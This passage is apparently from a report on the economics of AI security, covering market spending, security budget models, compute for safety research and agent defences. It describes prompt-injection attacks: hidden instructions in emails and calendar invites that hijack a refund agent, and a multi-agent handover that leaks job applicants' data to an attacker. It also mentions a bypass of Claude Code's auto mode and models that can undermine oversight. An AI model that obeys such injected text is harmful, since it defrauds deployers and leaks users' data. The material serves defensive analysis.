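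The regional figures cover all security spending. Gartner expects India to spend $3.4 billion in 2026, and in October 2025 it forecast $4 billion for the Middle East and North Africa. Together these are about 3% of the world total. In some regions, the main constraint may be a shortage of staff rather than money, since new tools are of limited use without the people they require. In the Forum's survey, 65% of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa lacked the people they needed to meet their security goals.

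### Start-ups and the firms that buy them

Investors are betting that spending on agents will grow. In the second quarter of 2026, AI security was the largest category of cybersecurity seed investment, which is a start-up's first substantial funding. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026), which uses data from the investment firm DataTribe, puts it at close to a quarter of all seed deals. All but one of the companies in the category were built around securing agents. Seed rounds are small, though, so a count of deals is a better guide to the number of new companies than to the money behind them.

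Larger security firms are quickly buying AI security companies. The biggest recent purchase is F5's agreement to buy Zenity for about $700 million, reported in December (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). A month earlier, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI for a reported $400 million and Dreadnode for a reported $95 million (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). In June, SailPoint bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*).

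In the cheapest deal with an estimated price, Upwind bought Aegis for about $30 million in shares when Aegis was nine months old and reportedly had no customers or revenue, according to Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026). Upwind was paying for two founders, their technology and a place in the market.

These five deals total about $1.4 billion, half of what Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. That money goes to the start-ups' shareholders, so it reflects what buyers expect to sell later, not how much protection anyone has now. The total depends heavily on which companies are classed as AI security companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) calls Varonis, which Proofpoint agreed to buy for $6.3 billion in October, an AI security specialist, but Software Strategies Blog groups it with data security vendors.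 Counting Varonis would raise the total to $7.7 billion.

Consolidation suits customers who want fewer suppliers. In ETR's survey, the share of respondents expecting to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026. But consolidation also creates a conflict of interest. Dreadnode attacks AI systems to find their flaws, and CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's findings in a product that defends them. That should improve the product, but customers who rely on both will be buying their defence from the same company that tests it.

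### What a deployer can buy

The retailer could protect its refund agent with a filter that inspects incoming emails and the agent's requests. F5 sells this kind of inspection. Otto reports an example from F5 in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. F5 says its controls can block the instruction and still let the agent read the invitation. But F5 is describing its own product, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests give reason to doubt that filters catch subtler attacks.

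Access control limits what an agent can reach, so it can help even when a filter has missed the attack. Zenity's software identifies each agent's purpose and which systems it can use, then sets boundaries. As Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote, "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action". For example, a refund request from a hijacked agent looks like any other, and only someone who knows what the agent should be doing can tell the difference.

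Such tools work only on software they can connect to. Otto notes that Zenity's enforcement extends only as far as each software platform allows, and that agents rarely stay on one platform. If the refund agent runs on a sales platform but sends payments through an outside service, a tool connected only to the sales platform might not detect the payment. F5 says that combining its traffic inspection with Zenity's knowledge of agents will close this gap, but the purchase has not yet gone through.

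Monitoring products show what an agent did and can limit the damage. Fiddler's software traces an agent's reasoning and tool use and flags changes in its behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA. CrowdStrike also sells a kill switch that lets an administrator stop an agent and cut its network access. Neither product recovers money already lost, such as the first fraudulent refund an agent issues. They are most useful when someone is watching and the losses build up slowly enough for that person to act.

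The retailer could also pay for testing. Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack strategies against models and agents. Known attacks are a sensible start, but CAISI's early exercise showed that attacks written for a specific model can succeed far more often. A company with enough skilled staff can write such attacks itself.

### What only the model's developer can fix

None of these products changes the model. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control or prompt injection. The retailer controls access, since it decides which accounts and tools its agent can use. It has much less control over prompt injection, because a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions comes largely from how its developer trained it.

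A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it deeply, so it can do little about the tendency except choose another model. A company that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, but that takes skill and can backfire, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found with claims of authority.

The developer is also the only party that can protect the original weights from theft, check the training data for tampering, and correct a model that misbehaves even when nobody has attacked it. A deployer may see symptoms of such failures in its logs, but it cannot look for the cause in training data it does not have. When the developer finds a fix, every customer can benefit at once.

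The top supply-chain concern in the World Economic Forum's survey was "inheritance risk", the inability to vouch for software, hardware and services that come from someone else. Sixty-six per cent of organisations assess how mature their suppliers' security is. For an AI model, the retailer can ask how the developer tests for hijacking, request the results and negotiate for notice before the model changes, but it still has to take much of what the developer says on trust.

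The developer also depends on the retailer, because the developer does not know that this retailer should refund only the card a customer paid with, or which staff can approve an exception. Suppose fraudsters send the agent 10,000 hijacking emails in a year. At the success rates from the competition described earlier, the emails would hijack the weakest model 850 times and the strongest 50 times. A $100 limit on each refund would cap the loss at $85,000 with the weakest model and $5,000 with the strongest. A few lines of the retailer's own code, allowing refunds only to the original card, would stop the fraudsters from collecting any of this money.

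## Deciding how much to spend

Restricting refunds to the original card costs the retailer almost nothing, so it should do it. Most protections are harder to judge. Hiring another tester or buying a monitoring product would each lower the risk a little further without removing it. Economists' simple rule is to keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. This works fairly well for fraud and data leaks, where a company can estimate what an incident would cost. It helps much less with the most severe risks, where the budget has to rest on very uncertain models or rules of thumb.

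### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this rule into what is now the best-known model of security budgets. It needs three things: the probability v that an attack would succeed against today's protection, the loss L if it does, and a function S(z, v) that gives the probability of success after the company spends a further z dollars. (L also allows for the chance that nobody attacks. A refund agent that reads strangers' emails will certainly face attacks, so that makes no difference here.) The expected loss without new spending is vL, and the company chooses z to maximise this:

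net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The model assumes that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money lowers it to zero. It also assumes that the company decides once how much to spend and is risk-neutral, which means it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000.

Suppose a breach of the refund agent would cost the retailer $5 million, and an attack has a 20% chance of causing one. Let S, the probability after the retailer spends z dollars on security, be v/(az + 1), where v is the initial 20% and a is 0.00001 per dollar. Spending $100,000 then halves the probability to 10%, and spending $300,000 in total cuts it to 5%.

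| Spending | Breach probability | Expected loss | Saving from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $2.50 |
| $216,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 | $1.00 |
| $400,000 | 4% | $200,000 | $0.40 |

The saving from the next dollar is avL/(az + 1)². Setting it equal to 1 gives z = (√(avL) − 1)/a. Here avL is 10, so the best spend is about $216,000. Spending $100,000 or $400,000 instead would leave the retailer only about $68,000 worse off.

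Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of function, v/(az + 1)ᵇ and v^(az + 1), and found that for both, the best outlay never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The retailer's $216,000 is 22% of its expected loss. The limit is easiest to see with v^(az + 1), where the best outlay is (ln y)/y of the expected loss if the first dollar saves y dollars. That fraction is zero when the first dollar saves only a dollar, peaks at 1/e when it saves $2.72, and then declines, because very effective protection removes most of the expected loss for little money. A company that treats 37% as a target will therefore usually overspend.

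The riskiest system doesn't always deserve the most money either. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) describe a hypothetical appliance maker that sorts its databases by value and vulnerability, then adds protection $1 million at a time as long as each million cuts expected losses by at least $1 million. The company spends $4 million on a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on another of the same value with an 80% chance. The example assumes that spending reduces risk faster for more vulnerable databases, so $3 million is enough to cut the second database's chance of a breach to about 1%.

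The 37% ceiling depends on the shape of the function. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built functions that meet all the original conditions but justify spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. Suppose $900,000 of protection eliminates an expected loss of $1 million, and each dollar spent reduces the loss by the same amount. The company should then spend the full $900,000. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think any of Gordon and Loeb's functions describes a real system. A company using the model has to estimate its own function, for instance by testing how often attacks succeed before and after it adds a control.

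### When other people bear the loss

The $5 million covers only the retailer's own losses. Suppose a breach would also cost its customers $15 million through stolen data and fraud. The total loss to society would then be $20 million, and the same formula gives a best spend of about $532,000, but the retailer has no financial reason to spend more than $216,000.

The extra $316,000 would save $632,000 in expected losses, but only $158,000 of that would go to the retailer. Getting the retailer to spend the extra amount would take liability, regulation or public money. If courts made the retailer pay for all of its customers' losses, it would choose to spend $532,000. A regulator could require the additional protection. A government could pay for part of it, and a $158,000 grant, conditional on the retailer spending the full $532,000, would leave the retailer no worse off.

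Courts already make companies pay for some of the harm they do to others, so part of the $15 million may belong in the retailer's own figure. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge how much. They also extended the model to cover attacks that protection diverts to other targets. If the retailer's new defences send fraudsters to another shop, society gains less than the retailer does, and the case for a subsidy is weaker.

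### Where the model strains

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because risk-neutrality is unrealistic in those cases. Most people would pay more than $10,000 to avoid a 1% chance of a $1 million loss if that loss would ruin them. Companies also can't lose more than they own. If a developer worth $10 billion could cause $500 billion of damage, even perfect liability law would leave it facing only 2% of the loss.

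Not knowing the probability of a breach is just as much of a problem. If the retailer's chance of a breach were 2% instead of 20%, the first dollar spent on security would reduce expected losses by only a dollar, and the best budget would fall from $216,000 to nothing. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's hijacking exercise suggests that a tenfold error is easy to make with AI systems.

Attackers also react to what defenders do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest in breaking in. It finds that the budgets Gordon and Loeb recommend are generally too low in that case, and that a defender may sensibly spend as much as the whole potential loss.

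A fixed annual budget can also be badly timed, because attacks tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model this in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, where each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one of their simulations, each attack sets off 0.6 further attacks on average, which raises the rate of attacks from a base of 27 to 67.5 in the long run. Protection also becomes obsolete in their model, so money spent long before a burst does less good. They find that a budget that responds to attacks works better than a fixed one. This gives the retailer a reason to hold some money back until somebody publishes a new way to hijack agents.

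### How much would a country pay to avoid extinction?

For the worst risks, one can start from the value people place on staying alive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), does this for the possibility that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year.

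In Jones's model, a country divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The baseline risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation the same size as the present population raises the optimum to 29.5%.

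Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied them, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2%. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in about 65% of the runs, while no spending was justified in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's value of life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years count, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety and the best baseline budget is zero. The same correction would lower the average from the simulations.

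This doesn't show that countries should spend nothing. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety, and very large budgets would make sense again. The right amount to spend therefore depends mostly on the size of the risk and how much the spending reduces it, and there is little evidence on either. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has said he can't give an exact figure.

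Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, though they don't name a share of GDP. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, even for people who give no special weight to the distant future. Jones's numbers are far above current spending. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly a hundred times what Gartner expects companies worldwide to spend on products that secure AI.

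### Who should give up the computing power?

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take chips from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether those chips should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At the start, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If it keeps this split, the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75%. Gan takes that number from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. A regulator wants to minimize this risk, but customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have had over the period (about two months' worth),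 and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

If the chips come from customers, those customers get less service now and AI progress stays on schedule. If the chips come from capability research, progress slows, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, though the world is also exposed to each level for longer. On balance, under Gan's baseline assumptions, a chip taken from capability research reduces the risk by 25% more than one taken from a customer.

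But slower research also finishes later, which delays the release of its chips for other uses. Customers lose more from that delay if they can use more of the chips. In Gan's baseline, the break-even point is 63.5% of all compute. If customers would end up with more than that, they would lose so much from the delay that they should give up chips now. If they would end up with less, some chips should come from capability research too. For example, customers should give up the chips if they could later use every freed chip, which would raise their share to 95%. Some should come from capability research if customers' share would stay at 45%.

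If the extra computing power for safety comes from what customers would otherwise use, the regulator can raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the developer instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and then tapers off. Starting high works better because early safety knowledge protects against more of the future danger, and because chips are worth less to customers while the models are weaker. If the probability of catastrophe is initially 25%, the tapered plan lowers it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point, although it helps more when customers can give up more compute.

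The choice between customers and research is sensitive to the inputs. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, a small cut hardly delays it, and research should contribute whatever customers can use later. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability work. But not all of that 73% is research, so the true research share could be below 64%. The 63.5% threshold itself ranges from 36.5% to 240% depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. (Above 100%, capability research should always contribute.)

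The drop from 75% to 51% deserves even less weight, because Gan assumed both the danger and the power of safety research to reduce it. Gan set the model so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, a safety budget of the same size leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model is more useful for thinking about who should pay, and when, than for predicting how much safety the money would buy. Changing the starting probability from 75% to 25% doesn't change the 63.5% threshold.

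### Minimum shares

A simpler approach is to pick a percentage. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, so that funding for this work would be comparable to funding for capability research. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers, along with a monthly limit on risk.

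A third would be a very large change, more than five times Anthropic's measured share of about 6% of research compute. In Gan's example, capability and safety research together take 55% of compute. A third of that is about 18% of all compute, somewhat more than the 14.8% that customers could pay for within the regulator's limit.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, and estimates that meeting it will take roughly 5–10% of employees. That figure is the staff needed to reach a set level of protection, whereas the call for a third of the budget doesn't specify what level of protection the money should achieve. The two figures can't be compared directly, since a company could have 10% of its staff guarding its weights and nobody studying whether its models deceive people.

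The staffing figure is also an expectation, not a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found the commitments so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them.

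Fixed shares have advantages. A percentage is easier to check than a claim that spending is adequate, and if it binds every developer, none of them can gain on its rivals by cutting safety. Gan also finds that a regulator could commit to constant shares before knowing how productive safety research will be and lose very little, provided safety work doesn't advance capability. In those cases, the chosen shares came within 0.3 percentage points of the best that a fully informed regulator could choose from the same options. When safety work does advance capability, the loss is roughly 5 to 11 points.

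In those cases, developers have a reason to relabel existing work as safety research. Suppose a developer spends $600 million of its $10 billion research budget on safety, and a new law requires it to spend a third. It could fund $2.7 billion of new safety work, or it could find $2.7 billion of existing projects that make models more reliable and call them safety research. Much of that relabelling would be accurate, and the developer would comply with the law, but its models would be no safer than before.

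A fixed share can also waste money, because it ignores what the next dollar would achieve. A company with $50 million left in its safety quota in December has an incentive to start a large experiment that nobody needs. Once it has met the quota, it may turn down a cheap project that would do a lot of good. The company can avoid both mistakes by following the Gordon–Loeb rule, provided that it can measure whether its spending reduces risk. A fixed share also gives up the benefit of spending more early on. In Gan's baseline, it leaves the probability of catastrophe almost 7 percentage points higher than the plan that starts high and tapers off.

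How much to spend also depends on how fast the field can grow. A third of what Anthropic spent on compute that didn't serve paying customers would have been about $430 million in the first half of 2025 and $2.2 billion a year later. A company that pays enough can get chips at that pace, but experienced safety researchers take years to train. If every developer had to expand its safety teams fivefold in a year, they would hire from one another, from universities and from government testing bodies, and much of the money would go into higher salaries for the same people. Agents can now do part of the work, which makes extra compute more useful than it would have been a few years ago, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results. Gan assumes that returns to safety compute diminish steeply, so doubling it from 5% to 10% of the total speeds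 up learning by only about a fifth.

A developer could instead decide how much risk it will accept and then spend enough to stay below that level. Stelling and colleagues recommend stating the limit as a probability and a severity, tying it to measurable warning signs, and pausing development if the safeguards fall short. All of the 12 companies scored below 25% on setting such limits. Until companies set them, a minimum share is a reasonable backstop, especially if it rises over several years as they train more people and if mixed projects don't count towards it.

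## Choosing and funding security research

A developer, foundation or government that has set a research budget still has to choose between projects that are hard to compare. A public library of security guides might take a few months and help thousands of companies a little. A chip that prevents anyone from extracting the model weights stored on it might take years and help only a few developers, though it could help them enormously. Before funding either, it makes sense to ask how much the project would reduce risk, how much work it would take, and whether someone else would pay for it anyway.

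### What the experts ranked highest

Gekker and colleagues tried to answer these questions for the whole field. They describe their agenda as the product of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, but each stage involved only some of them. Researchers from RAND, a think tank, and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and listed 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then added ideas at a workshop and scored projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it. The final list had 68 projects.

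The workshop scored importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort includes coordination and difficulty as well as money, so the result is not a return per dollar. The last term assumes that a new group would contribute as much as each existing group, regardless of size.

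| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Shared resource hub |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host |
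| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Information and incident sharing |
| 7 | Assessment and auditing protocols | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Formal verification | Common terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Background checks for sensitive staff |

The lists differ mainly because the most important projects are hard or crowded. A deterrence strategy would commit the US government to responses, such as sanctions, if another country stole or sabotaged American AI. It scored 46.9 for importance, compared with 8.8 for the resource hub, a public collection of security tools, guidance and training material. But the formula divides the strategy's score by about 260 and the hub's by about 4. Several government departments would have to agree on a strategy, while a small team could start a hub next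 month.

The hub's first place depends on one person's score. At most 14 people took part in the scoring, and the hub's published average and spread are possible only if twelve of them scored it and exactly one gave it a 5. The other eleven averaged less than half a point on the converted scale. If that one person had given it a 4, the hub would have dropped out of the top ten. The importance list is a little less sensitive to single scores, but changing one 4 to a 5 would have lifted formal verification from ninth to fourth.

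Information sharing and a risk management framework for agents appear on both lists. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score and would also appear on both, but the published table omits them. They may be the best value in the study, because they scored four times as high as the hub for importance and nearly matched it for cost-effectiveness.

Some of the authors could profit from these recommendations. Two are co-founders and shareholders of Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits and whose staff helped design the study. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. RAND sent the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations it covers, told them about the conflicts, and asked whether the method or the conclusions favoured the authors' businesses. This review is a serious safeguard, but it couldn't change who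 had been invited to take part. Most invitations went out through professional networks, which the authors acknowledge may have biased the sample. The tables are therefore a good source of research ideas, but they are a poor guide to which ideas to fund first.

### The priorities agreed in Singapore

In May 2026, scientists, officials and company researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The drafters started from the report by Bengio and colleagues and other research agendas, then revised the text as participants commented. The resulting list contains priorities that a large and varied group could accept, but the drafters didn't score or rank anything, so funders can't use it to decide what to drop when money runs short.

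The Singapore group put three problems first: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of models whose weights anyone can download, and models that can undermine human oversight. It estimated that downloadable models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Gekker and colleagues give more attention to theft, and rank confidential computing, the weight module and the deterrence strategy in their top ten for importance. Their approach protects a closed model, but it does nothing about a similar model that another company publishes six months later. For downloadable models, the Singapore group wants research on filtering dangerous material out of training data and on safeguards that still work after retraining.

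The two groups agree most about agents. Both want limits on what an agent can do, better ways to watch it while it works, and shared reports of what went wrong. The Singapore group also names prompt injection as a research priority, while Gekker and colleagues treat it as one of several ways to turn an agent against its owner. The Singapore group adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Some funding should therefore go to helping companies use what researchers have already found.

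### Keeping untrusted text from directing an agent

One promising approach to prompt injection is to limit what an attacker can achieve if a model is fooled. The retailer's refund agent could use a design called CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. The planning model receives the retailer's instructions but never sees the emails. It writes a short program to read each email, find the order number, look up the order, and issue a refund if the parcel was late. The second model reads the emails and extracts the details the program needs, such as the order number, but has no access to the refund tool. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of information, and can check each action against the retailer's rules.

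An email with hidden text can't add a step to this program, because the planner never reads the email. The hidden text can still mislead the second model about the order number or the delivery date, so the retailer still needs its rule that refunds go only to the original card.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports David C's doubt that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed. It proves that perfect prevention is impossible with the current design of models unless something enforces the separation between instructions and data, which is one reason to put the barrier outside the model. The proof doesn't rule out better defences, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences against injections and jailbreaks.

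The separation works well against known attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents built on five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. Most of the improvement came from two older models. Without protection, 36% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the test rather than immunity to stronger ones.

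The few attacks that still worked exploited the handover from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie. The first agent reads a database that contains a hidden instruction, and CaMeL correctly treats the text as untrusted. A coordinating agent then pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it sends the applicants' details to both Julie and the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and none of the attacks then succeeded.

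The protection makes agents less useful. On a second set of 112 professional tasks, the average completion rate of individual CaMeL agents was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of unprotected ones. The gap was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

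Better models won't remove all the limits of these designs. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that the designs rule out any task in which untrusted text has to determine the steps. For example, a user can ask an agent to summarise a supplier's email, but not to do whatever the email says.

The difficulty grows when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance to handle everything the agent might encounter. These plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 for simpler agents that use fixed tools. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also steer an agent down the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as the cookie notice the agent was supposed to close.

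Researchers disagree about how much of a burden the extra computing is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, and developers charge roughly by the amount of text. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, measured average delays for CaMeL of 105 to 165 seconds per task under attack, at least ten times those of unprotected agents, compared with 32 to 41 seconds for its own defence. A three-minute delay won't matter to a customer who has emailed about a late parcel, but it will drive away one waiting in a live chat.

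Developers are also training models to resist prompt injection directly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results from Anthropic in which an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the previous version and 16.5% against the best model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but only when Anthropic added a filter for incoming text and a check on outgoing actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, and a smaller Claude model did better. Safeguards outside the model are evidently useful even for the developer with the best published results.

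Developers already compete on this measure, so a foundation would add little by paying for more of the same training. It could do more by funding work on the handover between agents, especially between agents from different companies, and by paying skilled attackers to test the designs with claimed guarantees.

### Protecting model weights while a chip uses them

A developer can encrypt model weights on a disk or while they move between computers, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. At that point, someone who controls the machine might be able to copy them. Confidential computing moves decryption into a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read.

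Suppose a developer runs its model in a cloud company's data centre and sends the weights there encrypted. The chip produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the code running in the protected area. The developer's server checks this report and releases the decryption key only if the code is the approved version. The model can then answer customers' questions without the cloud company's administrators seeing the weights or the questions.

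Chips and cloud services with these features are already on sale, so most of the remaining work is engineering. Gekker and colleagues say that chipmakers lack a common format for attestations, that managing keys is hard at scale, and that companies need better data on how much the protection slows their models. Staff investigating an incident also can't see inside the protected area. Most current projects cover only running finished models, though training involves the same secrets.

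Even a perfect installation does not stop a customer with ordinary access from misusing the model or collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation. The protected area also relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who broke any one of them could expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues doubt that the protected area could withstand a long attack by a rich state.

For that, they propose a sealed device that stores the weights and can only run the model. It would have no operating system to break into, and it would erase itself if someone tampered with it. Firms in the field estimate that protection against state-level tampering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete device is probably several years away. The device would also have to be fast, and Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

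Among the 20 projects with published scores, the experts agreed most closely about the importance of confidential computing, but it ranked last for cost-effectiveness. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic are already building such systems, partly because banks and governments want proof that nobody else can read their data. The agenda's evidence of demand includes a joint paper by Anthropic and Irregular, which is credited under Irregular's former name. A new funder would do better to pay for a common attestation format or independent speed tests than to start another system.

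### Permission systems for agents

An employee's login usually gives access to everything the employee might need in a year. An agent that uses the login gets the same access, even if its task requires only one order record and the refund tool for ten minutes. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for a single task. Whenever the agent tries to act, software checks the request against a policy and allows it, refuses it or asks a person.

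People often approve dangerous commands when they review a coding agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which 1,053 paid software developers approved or rejected such requests. Once in each session, the organisers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers rejected it, while an automated check called auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The developers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

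Anthropic was testing its own product, and participants in a paid study may care less about a computer that isn't theirs. A check could also reach 100% by blocking every command, so the number of harmless ones it blocks matters too. Still, the difference is so large that constant human approval looks like a poor safeguard. Willison (2026), who writes about AI security, reported in August that an outside researcher had got past auto mode, and advises running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little to damage.

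The result complicates the advice from Gekker and colleagues, who warn against relying on one AI to review another. Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so a trick that fools the agent may also fool its reviewer. That is a good reason to want an independent check, but a tired person who approves nearly everything doesn't provide one. A more promising arrangement uses fixed rules where people can write them in advance, an automated reviewer for the rest, and a person only for rare actions that would be hard to reverse.

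*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems depend on policies set beforehand, and asks where those policies should come from. A few rules about cards and refund limits are enough for the retailer. But a general office assistant might book travel in the morning and edit a contract in the afternoon, and nobody can list every legitimate action in advance.

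Writing rules and reviewing requests therefore take up most of the time people spend on permissions. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each decision takes 30 seconds, one person spends 100 minutes a day on a single agent. Researchers could reduce this by summarising requests better, or by letting an agent act before review and undoing its work if the reviewer objects. The second approach suits a draft document better than a bank transfer. Companies will fund much of this work because it makes agents cheaper to run, but they have less reason to develop permissions that work across competitors' products.

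### Formal verification

Testing shows only how a system behaved in the cases somebody tried, while formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case. Engineers write down a property, such as "no program on this server can send more than 10 gigabytes a day to the outside". They then prove that the server's software has this property, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

A thief using that connection would need 200 days to copy a model whose weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. The limit would hold even if an AI agent on the server tried to break it, which matters because agents now work too fast for people to watch everything they do. Gekker and colleagues suggest similar proofs for the barriers between agents that share a machine, and for logs that an agent must not be able to alter.

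A proof covers only the property that the engineers wrote down. The 10-gigabyte limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. The proof may also fail if the hardware behaves differently from its description. Many of the properties people care about most have no precise definition. No one knows how to express "the agent never does anything harmful" mathematically, so researchers mostly verify the systems around a model.

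*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* offers a way to define one such property by comparing an agent with a hypothetical version that follows the same plan under the same monitoring, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A difference in behaviour between the two suggests that the injection caused harm. Engineers do not have to list everything the agent may reveal, because the task sets the standard.

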